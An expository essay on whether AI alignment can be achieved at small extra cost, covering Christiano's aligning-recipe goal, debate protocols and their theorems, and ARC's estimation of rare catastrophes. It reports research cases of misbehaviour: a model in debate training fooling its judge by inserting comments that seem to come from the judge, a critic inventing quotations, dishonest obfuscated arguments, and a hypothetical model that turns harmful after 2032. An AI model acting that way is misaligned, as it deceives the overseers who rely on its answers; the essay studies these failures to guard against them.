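Christiano first asked for a transformation from an arbitrary AI to an aligned one that takes a constant amount of work. Dai asked whether Christiano meant a procedure T that would turn any AI system A into an equally efficient aligned system T(A). Dai thought it obvious that no such procedure existed. He gave no reason, but even reading a network's weights takes work that grows with their number, and T would also have to repair finished systems whose skills and goals may be mixed together in ways nobody understands.

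Christiano agreed that constant work was too strong and restated the goal in terms of research programmes. One such programme might look for better classes of neural network and better optimisation algorithms, and run them on ever larger hardware. For each programme he wanted an *aligning recipe*, a general procedure for turning these intermediate products into an aligned AI that can compete with whatever the programme would have built from them. Ideally, the extra effort would grow sublinearly with the effort invested in the programme. This is more reasonable because the recipe starts before training and can change the optimiser's objective.

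Let x stand for the products that a programme P has reached at some stage, and E(x) for the effort it took to reach them. The strong claim is that for every programme P there is a recipe R such that, for every x that P reaches,

R(x) is aligned,

R(x) is about as capable as the system that P would build from x, and

extra effort of R on x / E(x) → 0 as E(x) → ∞.

A weaker claim is that some aligned system is about as capable as the best system anyone could build, at a similar cost. This follows from applying the strong claim to whichever programme is best. The weaker claim doesn't imply the strong one, as an example with invented capability scores illustrates.

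| Programme | Ordinary system | Best aligned version at small extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60 |
| B | 97 | 96 |
| C | 90 | 89 |

Programme A has no competitive aligned version, so the strong claim that every AI method has one is false. The weaker claim, that some aligned system can compete with the best unaligned one, is still roughly true, because the aligned version of B scores 96 and the best unaligned system scores 100. Someone who needs only one good aligned system can avoid A, whereas someone who promises to align every method has to deal with A and any other hard-to-align programme that people may invent later. But if A's unaligned system scored 200, the weaker claim would fail too, because the aligned version of B would be too far behind.

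Taylor thought it might be far easier to find a single good AI system than to convert arbitrary unaligned ones into aligned ones, and that if Christiano's approach failed, this would be the likely reason. She was still somewhat optimistic about his approach and pessimistic about the alternatives, but she saw this difficulty as a reason to pursue other approaches in parallel.

Christiano himself did not expect the strong claim to hold without exception. He suspected that some programmes have a recipe and others don't, and he expected some to be demonstrably hopeless. A year later, his *Prize for probable problems* (2018) still gave the long-term goal as finding, for every powerful AI technique, an aligned analogue that works nearly as well. But for the time being he was trying to match only AlphaZero-style systems and model-free reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns from reward without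 a separate model of the world. He thought these were the most likely forms of powerful AI in the short term and particularly hard to align, so whatever worked for them would probably work elsewhere.

Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. When a reader asked how much overhead would count as doom, he said he was aiming for sublinear overhead. He would become pessimistic if someone showed him that alignment would always add one or ten times the cost of the unaligned AI, and that argument would qualify for the prize. He would consider the approach doomed if the overhead grew faster than the cost of the unaligned AI.

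These thresholds compare the overhead with the cost of an AI, while the 2017 version compared it with the effort invested in a research programme. The difference matters because a recipe might take ten people a few years to find, a trivial share of the world's research on AI, and still double the cost of running every system that uses it.

### Many small costs

Dai agreed that efficient aligned systems almost certainly exist among all possible minds, but he doubted that people could find and build them as cheaply as unaligned ones. In Hubinger's terms, he was more worried about training competitiveness than performance competitiveness.

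He expected the extra cost to have many messy causes. An AI that serves complicated human values needs either a human controller or an elaborate process for working out what people value, whereas one that only maximises paperclips needs neither. The added complexity makes the system harder to design, program, maintain and secure. Whenever developers improve the design, they also have to keep it aligned with values that nobody can fully state.

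Costs like these can add up to a large disadvantage even if no single one is an obstacle. Suppose that alignment makes each of twenty stages of a project 3% more expensive, and that the increases compound. The total cost rises by a factor of 1.03^20, or about 1.8, and there is no one fundamental reason for the 80% increase.

Christiano replied that he hoped alignment would require only a sublinear amount of additional work. Another participant expected strong trade-offs between safety and performance. Christiano granted that alignment took some extra work, since people were already spending time on it, but he did not think it obvious whether the increase would be 1,000%, 10% or 0.1%. He had seen no strong argument that the overhead must be linear. He guessed it would be sublinear, though he considered both quite plausible.

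Some of the extra work on Dai's list probably shrinks as a share of the total, and some may not. Designing a way to learn human values is mostly done once. Checking that each new version is still aligned has to be repeated, and if the check always takes a tenth as much work as the improvement, the overhead grows in proportion to the work of improving the system. The other participant thought that the most powerful systems would be opaque and lightly constrained, with good models of the world and many ways to act on it, and that weakening any of these properties would make them much less capable. Christiano accepted most of that description. A method for aligning such systems would therefore have to leave them about as opaque and free to act as before, which rules out many obvious safety measures.

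### Combining methods

Dai also pointed out that even if programmes A and B each have an aligning recipe, somebody could combine their products into a more efficient unaligned AI for which neither recipe works. Conversely, the combination might have a recipe when A and B alone do not. Dai concluded that a meaningful claim would have to treat the whole world as one research programme.

Safety training of language models is a small example of the first problem. Huang and colleagues studied a model that lost much of its safety when it was trained to reason. Restoring some of that safety made the model less accurate.

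Christiano planned to get technique A working, then technique B, then the two together, choosing the order by guessing which combinations developers were likely to use. He expected that a researcher who could handle A and B separately could often handle them together, though some combinations would create new problems. He added that the plan had little chance of success without new abstractions.

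The cost of aligning combinations of AI techniques can grow faster than the cost of inventing the techniques, even if each combination is cheap to align. Suppose AI researchers invent n techniques at equal cost, and aligning each pair costs 1% as much as inventing one technique. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. With 10 techniques there are 45 pairs, and aligning all of them costs 4.5% as much as inventing the techniques. With 100 techniques there are 4,950 pairs, and the figure is 49.5%. Aligning groups of three or more would add to this. The total alignment cost can stay sublinear in the cost of research only if most combinations need no separate work, either because one argument covers many of them or because nobody uses them.

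### What a negative answer would look like

Christiano expected his search to produce either a transformation or a design that is hard to align, with an argument for why nobody can align it. The negative answer is that there is a programme P for which every recipe fails. Establishing this also requires a universal claim, about all recipes, so a list of failed attempts is not enough.

Dai asked in 2018 how anyone could show that this is impossible. Even if a mathematician proved that no recipe satisfies one formal definition of the problem, Dai argued, another definition might capture the informal problem equally well and allow a solution. Christiano answered that he did not want a rigorous proof and, for the same reason, doubted that one would be convincing on its own. He wanted informal reasoning strong enough to conclude that researchers won't find a way around the problem. A good critic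 would point out a difficulty, try the plausible responses and show that the natural fixes keep failing.

None of the prize winners argued that every version of the approach must fail. Dai received $5,000 for arguing that an AI might not be able to learn to be helpful, and to keep its user in control, from tasks broken into small pieces. Another reader received $3,000 for giving reasons to think that protecting such a system against manipulation would be harder than Christiano hoped, and a third received $2,000 for explaining a constraint on the design. Christiano found the criticism useful for clarifying his thinking.

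Taylor thought a negative answer would be useful because a clearly stated obstruction would show researchers which weaker version of the problem to work on. A negative answer would also help convince people that they must coordinate, because an aligned AI could not simply outcompete unaligned ones. Christiano thought that if he could show that a particular research programme was dangerous in this way, he could persuade people to treat it with care.

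Dai objected that a demonstration that one design is hard to align would not show that aligned AI in general is uncompetitive, and that the people who need convincing would assume some other design works. Christiano accepted this but thought the demonstration would be enough. Developers might switch to a programme without the problem. If they continued with the dangerous one, they might at least agree that it needed other safeguards.

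The invented scores above show when Christiano's answer works. If programme A resists alignment and scores 100, governments can forbid it and developers lose only 3 points by moving to B. This narrow rule restricts them much less than a halt to all large training runs would. If A scores 200 instead, every developer has a strong reason to break the rule, and has mainly learned from the demonstration where to find the most powerful systems.

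### The translation problem

Christiano already had a candidate for an obstruction in 2017. It concerned algorithms that build a model of a human and then optimise against the model to do useful work. Suppose that a system learns to predict how highly a bilingual person would rate any translation, and then searches for

y* = the y that maximises H(x, y),

where x is the original sentence, y is a possible translation and H is the predicted rating. After a modest search, y* is probably a good translation. After an extremely powerful search, it may be a text that gets a high rating for some other reason, for instance because it exploits a flaw in H or manipulates the reader. Christiano thought that this example could well be an insurmountable obstruction, which would make his most ambitious goal impossible.

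Christiano's usual remedy was to break a task into pieces, as in iterated amplification. His *Universality and security amplification* applies this remedy to manipulation. The essay defines an "attack" as a sequence of messages that makes a person stop cooperating, and proposes dividing every task into questions too simple to contain one. Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random simple questions would contain no attack, but quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰.

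The essay acknowledges that translation is hard to handle this way, an example it credits to Dai. A person who has learned from many pairs of English and French sentences may be able to use that knowledge only by translating. If they can't write it down as rules, they can't divide it among helpers who each see a few words. Christiano proposed dividing the task anyway and accepting worse translations. After enough rounds, the system might know no French and be able to suggest only consulting a dictionary. He hoped that it could then relearn the language from outside sources, including human experts. This would not remove the risk of manipulation, but it might separate that risk from the problem of training the AI.

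Helpers could also try to rebuild the skill of translation from small questions, such as what a phrase might mean, whether it is an idiom, or which rule of grammar could have produced it. Dai replied that this relies on explicit knowledge of linguistics, which a network may find harder to learn than translation itself. The only way he knew to match the best machine translator was to have each person do the work of a single artificial neuron and ignore everything they know about the two languages.

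The obstruction could force linear overhead if the safe system needs extra computation for every sentence. Suppose the ordinary translator uses 1 unit of computation per sentence, and a group working in small pieces needs 20 units to reach the same quality. The safe system then uses twenty times as much computation, whether it translates a million sentences or a billion. Now suppose the group could instead use 100 million units once to produce a complete account of the language, and then translate at 1 unit per sentence. The extra computation would be a hundred times the ordinary amount for the first million sentences, but only 10% of the ordinary amount for a billion. The overhead therefore depends largely on whether people can extract a skill from its owner once or have to consult the owner safely every time.

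Iterated amplification is a partial answer, because it trains a fast network to imitate the slow group. The finished network can need no more compute to run than an unaligned one, and the group has to work only on the training examples. Taylor gave the general form of the argument: a person can spend a day overseeing a decision the AI made in a second, as long as people oversee only a small fraction of its decisions. If they check one decision in a million and spend eight hours on each check, they work 28,800 seconds for every million seconds of the AI's work, an overhead of about 3%. Total overhead grows linearly with the AI's work if that fraction has to stay the same, and sublinearly if it can fall. But a powerful search for high ratings is likely to turn up rare, extreme texts, and someone who checks one text in a million at random will nearly always miss a single manipulative one.

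Dai raised the problem again in 2018, arguing that iterated amplification could be aligned if it divided tasks finely enough, or achieve state-of-the-art performance if it divided them less finely, but could not do both. A competitor could use the same design with larger pieces and get a better product. Dai asked whether Christiano was "cheating" if he did not have to match that competitor, since aligned AI could then use techniques that its rivals could not.

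Christiano answered that he was trying to compete only with a particular set of techniques. He regarded a human translator as a useful but possibly harmful source of data, and thought each such source needs its own solution. For translation, this means reasoning about human psychology. If the source were a message from aliens, people might have to agree not to use it. He did not think this was an especially important part of the problem.

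Dai found the boundary hard to locate. A sufficiently capable reinforcement learner could learn to run any other AI technique inside its own network, so matching reinforcement learning seemed to require matching everything. Christiano replied that he needed an aligned version of the optimisation done by the learning algorithm, not of every method the trained agent might later choose to use. His test was whether the same difficulty would arise if a trustworthy human were in the AI's place. If it would, he did not count it as part of the alignment problem.

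The restriction makes the goal easier to reach, but it also weakens the link to the adoption argument, since a developer who falls behind won't care which part of the problem the missing capability belonged to. The restriction also excludes more than it may have seemed to in 2018, because the leading systems of 2026 begin by learning to imitate human writing, and so much of their ability comes from skills that people have but cannot explain.

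By 2020 Christiano was working on a different translation problem. *"Unsupervised" translation as a safety problem* describes a model that has a great deal of text in two languages but no translations between them. The model may come to understand both languages, but nobody can check its translations, so nobody can train it to translate honestly. The danger no longer depends on a search that manipulates its judges. Christiano thought such problems justified scepticism about whether alignment methods could scale at all, and he made this one the main focus of his conceptual work. ELK, in which an AI knows about tampering that people cannot see, has the same structure.

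### A solution or a clear obstruction

Christiano's experience with theoretical problems led him to expect a definite answer, either yes or no. In *My research methodology*, he wrote that almost all problems in theoretical computer science and mathematics tend to get such an answer. He put worst-case alignment in this class, although he considered alignment in practice messier. He saw a similar pattern in engineering, where people eventually learn either how to improve an engine or what physical limit stops them.

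Sorting is an example of a clear obstruction. Suppose a program must sort n items and can learn about them only by comparing two at a time. There are n! possible orders, and each comparison has two outcomes, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k orders. The program therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, which is 22 for ten items. This argument covers every program that sorts by comparison. It also shows a way around the limit, since a program that can read the items as small whole numbers may sort them faster without comparing them. Taylor's example from statistics has the same form. A learner can have good guarantees when its test cases come from the same distribution as its training cases. When the two distributions are clearly distinguishable, nothing in the training data can separate a model that will generalise from one that won't.

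The famous exception is P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. It was still open in late 2026. Christiano acknowledged that worst-case alignment might be as hard, but he thought such cases were rare and worth studying anyway. Researchers have at least learned why P versus NP is difficult to settle. Taylor noted that the theory is useful even without a proof, because it separates tractable problems from intractable ones in practice.

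Christiano conceded that the statement of the alignment problem, unlike those of these examples, is "incredibly imprecise", because nobody has fixed what counts as a plausible failure or which facts about the world a method may rely on. He believed that researchers were working towards a precise problem and could make progress before they reached it. That is more plausible for the positive answer than for the negative one. People can build and test a recipe without a perfect definition of alignment. A negative answer needs a precise definition of an aligned version of an algorithm, just as the sorting bound needs a definition of a comparison, and researchers still disagree about that definition.

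Partial obstructions are easier to find. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one for a family of proposals that try to expose a human simulator by adapting it to another task, such as predicting how uncertain people are. In the counterexample, training produces a simulator that is scrambled so that it can't be adapted this way. Cryptographers widely consider it plausible that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can do anything with it except run it, and much simpler scrambling would defeat these proposals. If simulating a human is much simpler and faster than translating honestly, a scrambled simulator can also be simpler and faster, so preferring simple or fast reporters does not help. This argument rules out the whole family of proposals, but not other approaches to ELK.

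The main reason to doubt that researchers will find a general answer is Dai's suggestion that alignment may make AI less competitive for many unrelated reasons. If so, they may never find either a general method that avoids most of this loss or a proof that no such method exists. Taylor thought they would still learn something close to an obstruction. She expected that in less than ten years they could have tried to align many algorithms and found each time that the aligned version lacked some source of power. They would then add an aligned version of that source and find another one missing, until they had good reasons to believe the process would never end.

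Early failures would be evidence about the methods people had tried, and Christiano warned against reading too much into them. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he observes that many technical problems feel intractable but are solved after ten years of work. His expectation seems reasonable for a single technique with a stated definition of success, where researchers have already settled some narrow questions, but it is closer to a hope when applied to every programme that might produce powerful AI. Taylor's ten years end in 2027, and in August 2026 Christiano was still unsure whether existing methods would last until AI became broadly superhuman.

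## Debate protocols that limit the cost of honesty

In *debate*, a family of alignment methods, two AI systems argue about a question in front of a weaker judge, under rules meant to make honesty the winning strategy. Researchers have proved bounds on how much computation a system needs to argue honestly.

Christiano's requirement takes a simple form here. Let T be the computation that a system needs to do a task, and H the computation that it needs to do the task and defend an honest answer in a debate. The strict requirement is

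H ≤ (1 + ε) T,

where ε is a small overhead. The judge must also need only a manageable amount of human labour. The theorems about debate are looser, because they limit how fast H grows and ignore constant factors. A bound of O(T log T), for example, means that H is at most some fixed multiple of T log T once T is large.

### The original game

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two agents on a zero-sum game in which they take turns making short statements until a person decides which of them said the most true and useful things. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues wanted the agents to be about as strong as agents trained with no safety measures, so they put no restrictions on the agents' design. After training, a developer can take an agent's first answer and skip the debate, which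 keeps the cost of running the system low.

A debate is short because it follows only one branch of an argument. Suppose one agent, the proposer, states how many prime numbers there are below 2^100 and how many are in each half of that range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong. The other agent, the critic, picks that half, and the proposer splits it again. After 100 rounds they reach a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues proved that debate with perfect play can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and any amount of time.

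Their theorem puts no limit on the debaters' computation. An honest proposer in this example needs exact counts, which take very roughly 2^50 steps, or 10^15, by the best method the paper cites. An unaligned system that counted the primes would have to do the same work, so there is no alignment tax yet. But if an AI had learned a shortcut that gave the total quickly and did not work for smaller ranges, T would be small while H stayed near 10^15. The honest proposer would still win in principle, but the computation would be impractical for any developer. Irving and colleagues acknowledged the general problem that systems trained by debate will be weaker than their rivals if winning debates takes more capacity than knowing the answers.

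### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) limits the honest debater's computation. In its model, the honest side must be able to win in time polynomial in the size of the question, even against an opponent with unlimited time. The judge must do far less work than either debater.

These debate protocols treat human judgement as a black box that answers questions but can't be inspected. The debaters have to predict its answers accurately from what they learned in training, and only the judge asks actual people. The number of questions the judge asks therefore determines how much human labour a debate requires.

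In the simplest version, the same question always gets the same human answer. Suppose that a step-by-step procedure settles a yes-or-no question in T steps, some of which require human judgement of a text of length l. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that there is a protocol in which the honest side always wins and

- each honest debater does O(T log T) work,
- the judge does O(l log T) work, and
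- the judge asks for O(1) human judgements, a number that does not grow with T.

The proposer writes out every step, the critic points to one step it disputes, and the judge checks only that step. Suppose the task is to add 3, 1, 4, 1 and 5, and a dishonest proposer claims the answer is 15 instead of 14, writing the running totals 3, 4, 8, 10, 15. The critic does the same sum, gets 3, 4, 8, 9, 14, and points to the fourth total. The judge sees that 8 + 1 is not 10. With a million steps, the critic needs only 20 bits to identify the wrong step, and the judge still checks only one step.

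The bound is far better than the exponential computation that the 2018 theorem allows, but it does not meet the strict requirement. Even if each debater did exactly T steps, the two together would use 2T steps during training, because the critic would repeat the proposer's work. The log T factor could make the overhead worse as tasks grow, since log T doubles when T goes from a million to a trillion.

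People also disagree, so a second theorem allows human answers to be probabilistic. It requires that if no answer's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final result changes by less than Kδ, for some number K. The honest side then wins at least three-fifths of the time, with O(K²T log T) work for each debater and O(K²) human judgements. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on caffeine and learning, in which the proposer might exclude a study and estimate that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If the critic objects, the judge asks a sample of people, and the proposer wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

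The theorem guarantees only that the number of judgements stays the same as tasks get longer, and that number can be large. With K = 1, the published protocol requires 192 × 150² × log 100 samples, or about 20 million, to settle a single objection. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose these constants to make the proof work, and a practical version could surely use fewer samples.

A more serious difficulty is that T measures the length of an argument written out in steps that people can judge, which may be much longer than the computation that led the AI to its answer. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later post on the same research, notes that this human-judgeable version can be too long for the AI to produce at all. Suppose an AI reaches its answer in a million steps and the human-judgeable version takes the cube of that, or 10^18. Even if the honest debater's work is close to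 the length of that version, it is a trillion times the work of an unaligned rival that simply gives the answer.

### How a cheap lie can be expensive to refute

Debaters can try to avoid writing out the whole argument. In a recursive debate, the proposer gives a few subclaims that together support its answer, the critic chooses one to dispute, and they repeat this with the disputed subclaim until they reach a claim that a person can judge. This works well if the critic can tell which subclaim is false.

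In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano described how a dishonest debater can build an argument that both sides know is wrong somewhere, although neither knows where. They named this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

Suppose that a number is the product of two large secret primes. Both debaters can quickly test that the number is not prime, but neither has the computing power to find its factors. A dishonest proposer claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors up to its square root into two ranges, and claims that neither range contains a factor. Exactly one of these two claims is false, but the critic would have to factor the number to know which. If the critic guesses, it has an even chance of picking the false claim in each round, so after 20 rounds it has about a one in a million chance of having picked correctly every time, while the proposer has used almost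 no computation.

Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to defeat debate, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments that depend on factoring. Debates between people about physics worried them more, where they saw no easy way to distinguish dishonest arguments of this kind from honest ones. They also found a general method for constructing such arguments. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong, argues for it, and repeats the process many times. It ends up with either a true claim to defend or a collection of false claims that it can assume to defend its answer.

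This is a competitiveness failure as well as a failure of honesty. The honest side could win with enough computation, but it would need vastly more than its opponent, so training on any realistic compute budget may reward the dishonest side. Ignoring all large arguments would be uncompetitive too. Barnes and Christiano concluded that one could trust an argument only if a random search would probably find a flaw in it if it were wrong, either because the argument is small or because it would take many flaws to make it fail. They thought that many important decisions could not be justified by such arguments, and suspected that the problem also affected iterated amplification.

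### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules so that the critic no longer has to find the flaw. The *prover* breaks a claim into subclaims, and the *estimator* gives a probability that each is true. The prover then chooses a subclaim to pursue and says whether its estimated probability is too high, too low or about right. The prover scores points when it correctly identifies an error in the estimates, and the estimator loses the same number.

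In the factoring example, suppose the prover divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. The estimator knows that one range contains a factor but not which, so it gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. The prover does not know which range it is either, so whichever claim it picks is probably true, and the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. After another division into ten, the estimate is off by about one percentage point. The prover therefore earns very little by hiding a flaw that it cannot find itself.

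The same rule can hurt an honest prover. If a conclusion needs all ten subclaims to be true, an estimator that unfairly gives each one a 10% chance of being false can cast doubt on the conclusion while making only small errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the honest prover's argument to be *ρ-stable*, meaning that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. For ten subclaims that must all be true, ρ is 10. If a conclusion depends on what most studies found, and two-thirds of them support it, ρ is only 4, because a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn it.

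Suppose that the argument has d levels, that each claim divides into q subclaims, that the honest prover can answer all of them, and that every division is ρ-stable. The theorem then has two parts. An honest prover scores at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does. And for any strategy the prover might use, there is an estimator that holds its average score to at most

p/ρ^(d+1) + η,

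where p is the share of questions that the prover answers correctly and η is a margin of error. A prover that is right only 60% of the time therefore gets at most about 60% of the guaranteed honest score. This second part holds even if the prover's argument is unstable. A true claim with no stable argument simply loses, so instability makes the system less useful but does not make it trust a lie. (Three researchers who joined the project later found an error in the first version's main theorem, and these statements follow the corrected version of July 2026.)

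The remaining cost falls mainly on the estimator, which may need

O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²)

operations, where n is the length of the question and each operation may be a call to a system as large as the prover. This number does not depend on how many weights the prover has, so larger models do not automatically face a larger multiple. But it grows very quickly with q. The factor q · 2^(3q) is 128 for two subclaims, 1,536 for three and about 10 billion for ten.

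An argument with three levels and three subclaims per claim has 27 basic claims. If the majority decides and all three subclaims are true at every level, ρ is 1.5. If the question is also 1,000 symbols long and η is a tenth of the honest prover's guaranteed score, the expression comes to about 35 billion, before any hidden constant. Checking the 27 claims directly would take far less computation. Because η has to shrink along with the honest score, the bound grows with depth as ρ^(2d), or 2.25^d in this example. The number of basic claims grows as 3^d, so the bound falls below it only in enormous arguments. If ρ² is larger than q, it never does. This is only an upper bound, and a real estimator might do much better, but the theorem does not guarantee an overhead that developers would accept.

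### Results from 2026

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same kinds of arguments. The proposer states which subclaims are true, and the critic calculates the argument's fragility, ρ, from its structure. If ρ is above an agreed limit, the proposer loses at once. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim. The critic does not have to know which subclaims are false.

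Suppose a conclusion follows if most of 99 papers support it, and the proposer claims 66 do. If the conclusion is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers do not support it, so a random choice among the 66 finds one that does not about a quarter of the time. With d levels, a single debate catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^d. The table compares three arguments with three levels and 99 subclaims per claim, so each has 970,299 basic claims.

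| What the conclusion needs | ρ | ρ³ |
|---|---|---|
| A majority, when 66 of 99 support it | about 4 | 64 |
| A majority, when 50 of 99 support it | 50 | 125,000 |
| All 99 | 99 | 970,299 |

In the first case, 200 debates would catch a lie about 96% of the time. The number of debates needed grows roughly as the 0.3 power of the number of basic claims. This growth is sublinear, as Christiano's test requires, but it is measured against the length of the human-readable argument, not the cost of an unaligned AI. In the last case the exponent is 1, so debate saves no work.

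Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box. The critic and the judge must together consult human judgement, or the critic's predictions of it, on the order of ρ^d times. This is close to the kind of clear obstruction that Christiano hoped to find, and it implies that a substantially better method would have to stop treating human judgement as a black box. The result is a problem for long proofs and computer programs, in which one mistake can invalidate the whole. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had already suggested in their work on prover-estimator debate that AI systems could write mathematical steps in a form that a computer can check, and leave less precise claims to debate.

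Two other results reduce different parts of the work that debate requires. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, showed that a judge needs to read very little of a debate, only 23 bits if a circuit of about a million logic gates can compute the answer. But the debaters in this model are again all-powerful, so the result limits only the judge's work. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, removed the second debater. They doubted that developers could count on two AI systems of equal ability, one of them truthful. In their protocols, a single system proves to the judge that it carried out a given computation correctly, provided that a small share of wrong human answers would not change the result. The computation has to be specified in advance, however, whereas a debater can divide up a problem as it goes.

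### Whether training finds the honest strategy

All of these theorems show that certain strategies exist, but a developer has to find them by training. The gap between the two is especially wide in prover-estimator debate, where the proof constructs the estimator through a series of corrections that use the right answers, which would take exponential computation to obtain. The right estimator also depends on the prover's strategy, which changes during training. Li and colleagues' protocol is better in this respect because the critic's honest strategy works against every opponent.

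Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained agents to play prover-estimator games and found that the agents did not reliably learn the behaviour the theory predicts. Some exploited weaknesses in the estimator, and others settled into play that conveyed no information. Irving and colleagues had worried in 2018 about another failure, in which both agents become honest, forget how to expose lies, and then lose to an agent that starts lying again. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), accordingly lists "exploration guarantees", assurances that training will try enough strategies to find good ones, among the things debate still needs, along with good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments.

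In the most informative experiment so far, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026). In one version, the model wrote solutions and the judge rewarded them directly. In another, the same model also played a critic that argued against each solution. A third version used no judge and rewarded answers that matched an answer key.

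| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge, for instance by inserting comments that seemed to come from the judge, and its accuracy peaked and then fell. Accuracy stayed near its peak with debate. This stability matters because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

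Although debate produced more correct solutions here, the critic did not become honest, because honesty was not its best strategy. Even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, it learned to quibble over ambiguous wording, since it scored only when the judge rejected a solution. Against a weaker judge, it invented quotations. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at great length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think fooling the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

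### What debate training costs

Debate took more training steps than the judge-only method to reach its best accuracy. Kenton and colleagues had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and only half of each batch taught the model to solve problems. If progress were proportional to both, which it rarely is, the model would need eight times as many steps to learn the same amount. The two roles shared one set of weights and may have interfered with each other, but separate weights would have doubled the memory required. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, adding a rebuttal by the solver restored nearly all of the lost accuracy but made the debate longer. If a wider gap between judge and debater always requires more rounds, the overhead will grow as AI systems improve.

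Whether debate has an alignment tax in performance depends on what it is compared with. It gained about two points over the judge-only method, a negative tax, but lost about two and a half against the answer key. Irving and colleagues had anticipated the second result, warning that debate might struggle to compete with training in environments that need no human input. A developer who has an answer key will use it, so debate has to be competitive on tasks that lack one, where it is also much harder to measure whether debate works.

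## Explaining a network at no more than the cost of training it

Debate trains a system through the arguments it gives to a judge, without requiring anyone to look inside the network. Instead of relying on arguments, ARC's researchers want to work out from a network's weights how it will behave, even on inputs nobody has tried. They want this to take no more than a fixed multiple of the compute used to train the network.

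### Failures too rare to find by sampling

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) starts from a plan in which a developer builds a detector that returns 1 if an AI's output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. One algorithm searches for kinds of input that make catastrophes likely, while training changes the AI to make them unlikely. Both the search and the training need an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. Developers usually get one by running the AI on random inputs and counting the catastrophes, but if the probability is p, it takes about 1/p runs to see a single one.

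Very small probabilities matter because behavior that almost never occurs on today's inputs may occur all the time once circumstances change. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) imagines a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032, and then does something completely different. Testers could change the dates on some newspaper articles, but an intelligent model might notice that other details don't fit. Hilton suggests filling in details such as the president's name at random, so that a tiny fraction of the articles are convincing by luck. A method that can estimate tiny probabilities could then reveal the danger even if no tester produced a convincing article.

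ARC illustrates how knowledge of a network's structure could help in estimating the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose the detector returns 1 exactly when three independent conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸, and finding one by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate the probability of each with about a million runs and multiply the results, using about 3 million runs in all.

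The saving depends on the conditions being independent. If the same unusual inputs triggered all three, the true probability would be one in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of 10¹². The explanation therefore has to describe correctly how the network's parts interact. ARC does not expect people to read such explanations, which may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. A separate algorithm would use them to calculate the probability.

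### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture is the *matching sampling principle*. Let M be a type of network, θ its weights, and M_θ(x) its output on a random input x. In its first form, the principle holds that every type of network has an estimator G, and every setting of the weights has an explanation π of length at most O(|θ|), such that for every tolerance ε > 0

- G runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²),
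- (G(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² Var[M_θ(x)], and
- G is mechanistic.

Here Time(M_θ) is the time of one run of the network, E is the average over inputs, and Var is the variance of the output. Averaging 1/ε² random runs takes about this much time and gives about this much squared error. With ε = 0.01, for example, G may take up to a fixed multiple of the time of 10,000 runs, and its error may be at most 1% of the output's standard deviation.

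ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but roughly, a mechanistic estimator must deduce its answer from the network's structure and never assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose that a network has 1,024 possible inputs, that a crude analysis predicts an average output of 0, and that the network returns 1 on each of the 100 inputs somebody tries. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator without a better explanation has to answer 100/1,024, or about 0.1, because it keeps the prediction of 0 for the other 924 inputs. This caution matters because a deceptive AI behaves differently on untested inputs. If the network does always return 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation, and an estimator that had it would answer correctly.

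The principle's meaning depends mostly on the undefined word, because ordinary sampling already meets the other two conditions on average. Nobody can prove or refute the principle in general until someone defines that word. ARC's researchers think they agree well enough about particular algorithms for the principle to guide their work.

The requirement as stated has a loophole, because π could contain the right answer and G could copy it. To close this loophole, ARC gives the network a second input c, the context, and requires G to be accurate on average over random contexts. If M_θ plays chess, for instance, c could be the position from which a game starts. An explanation of limited length cannot list the answer for every position, so it has to contain something more general about how the network plays.

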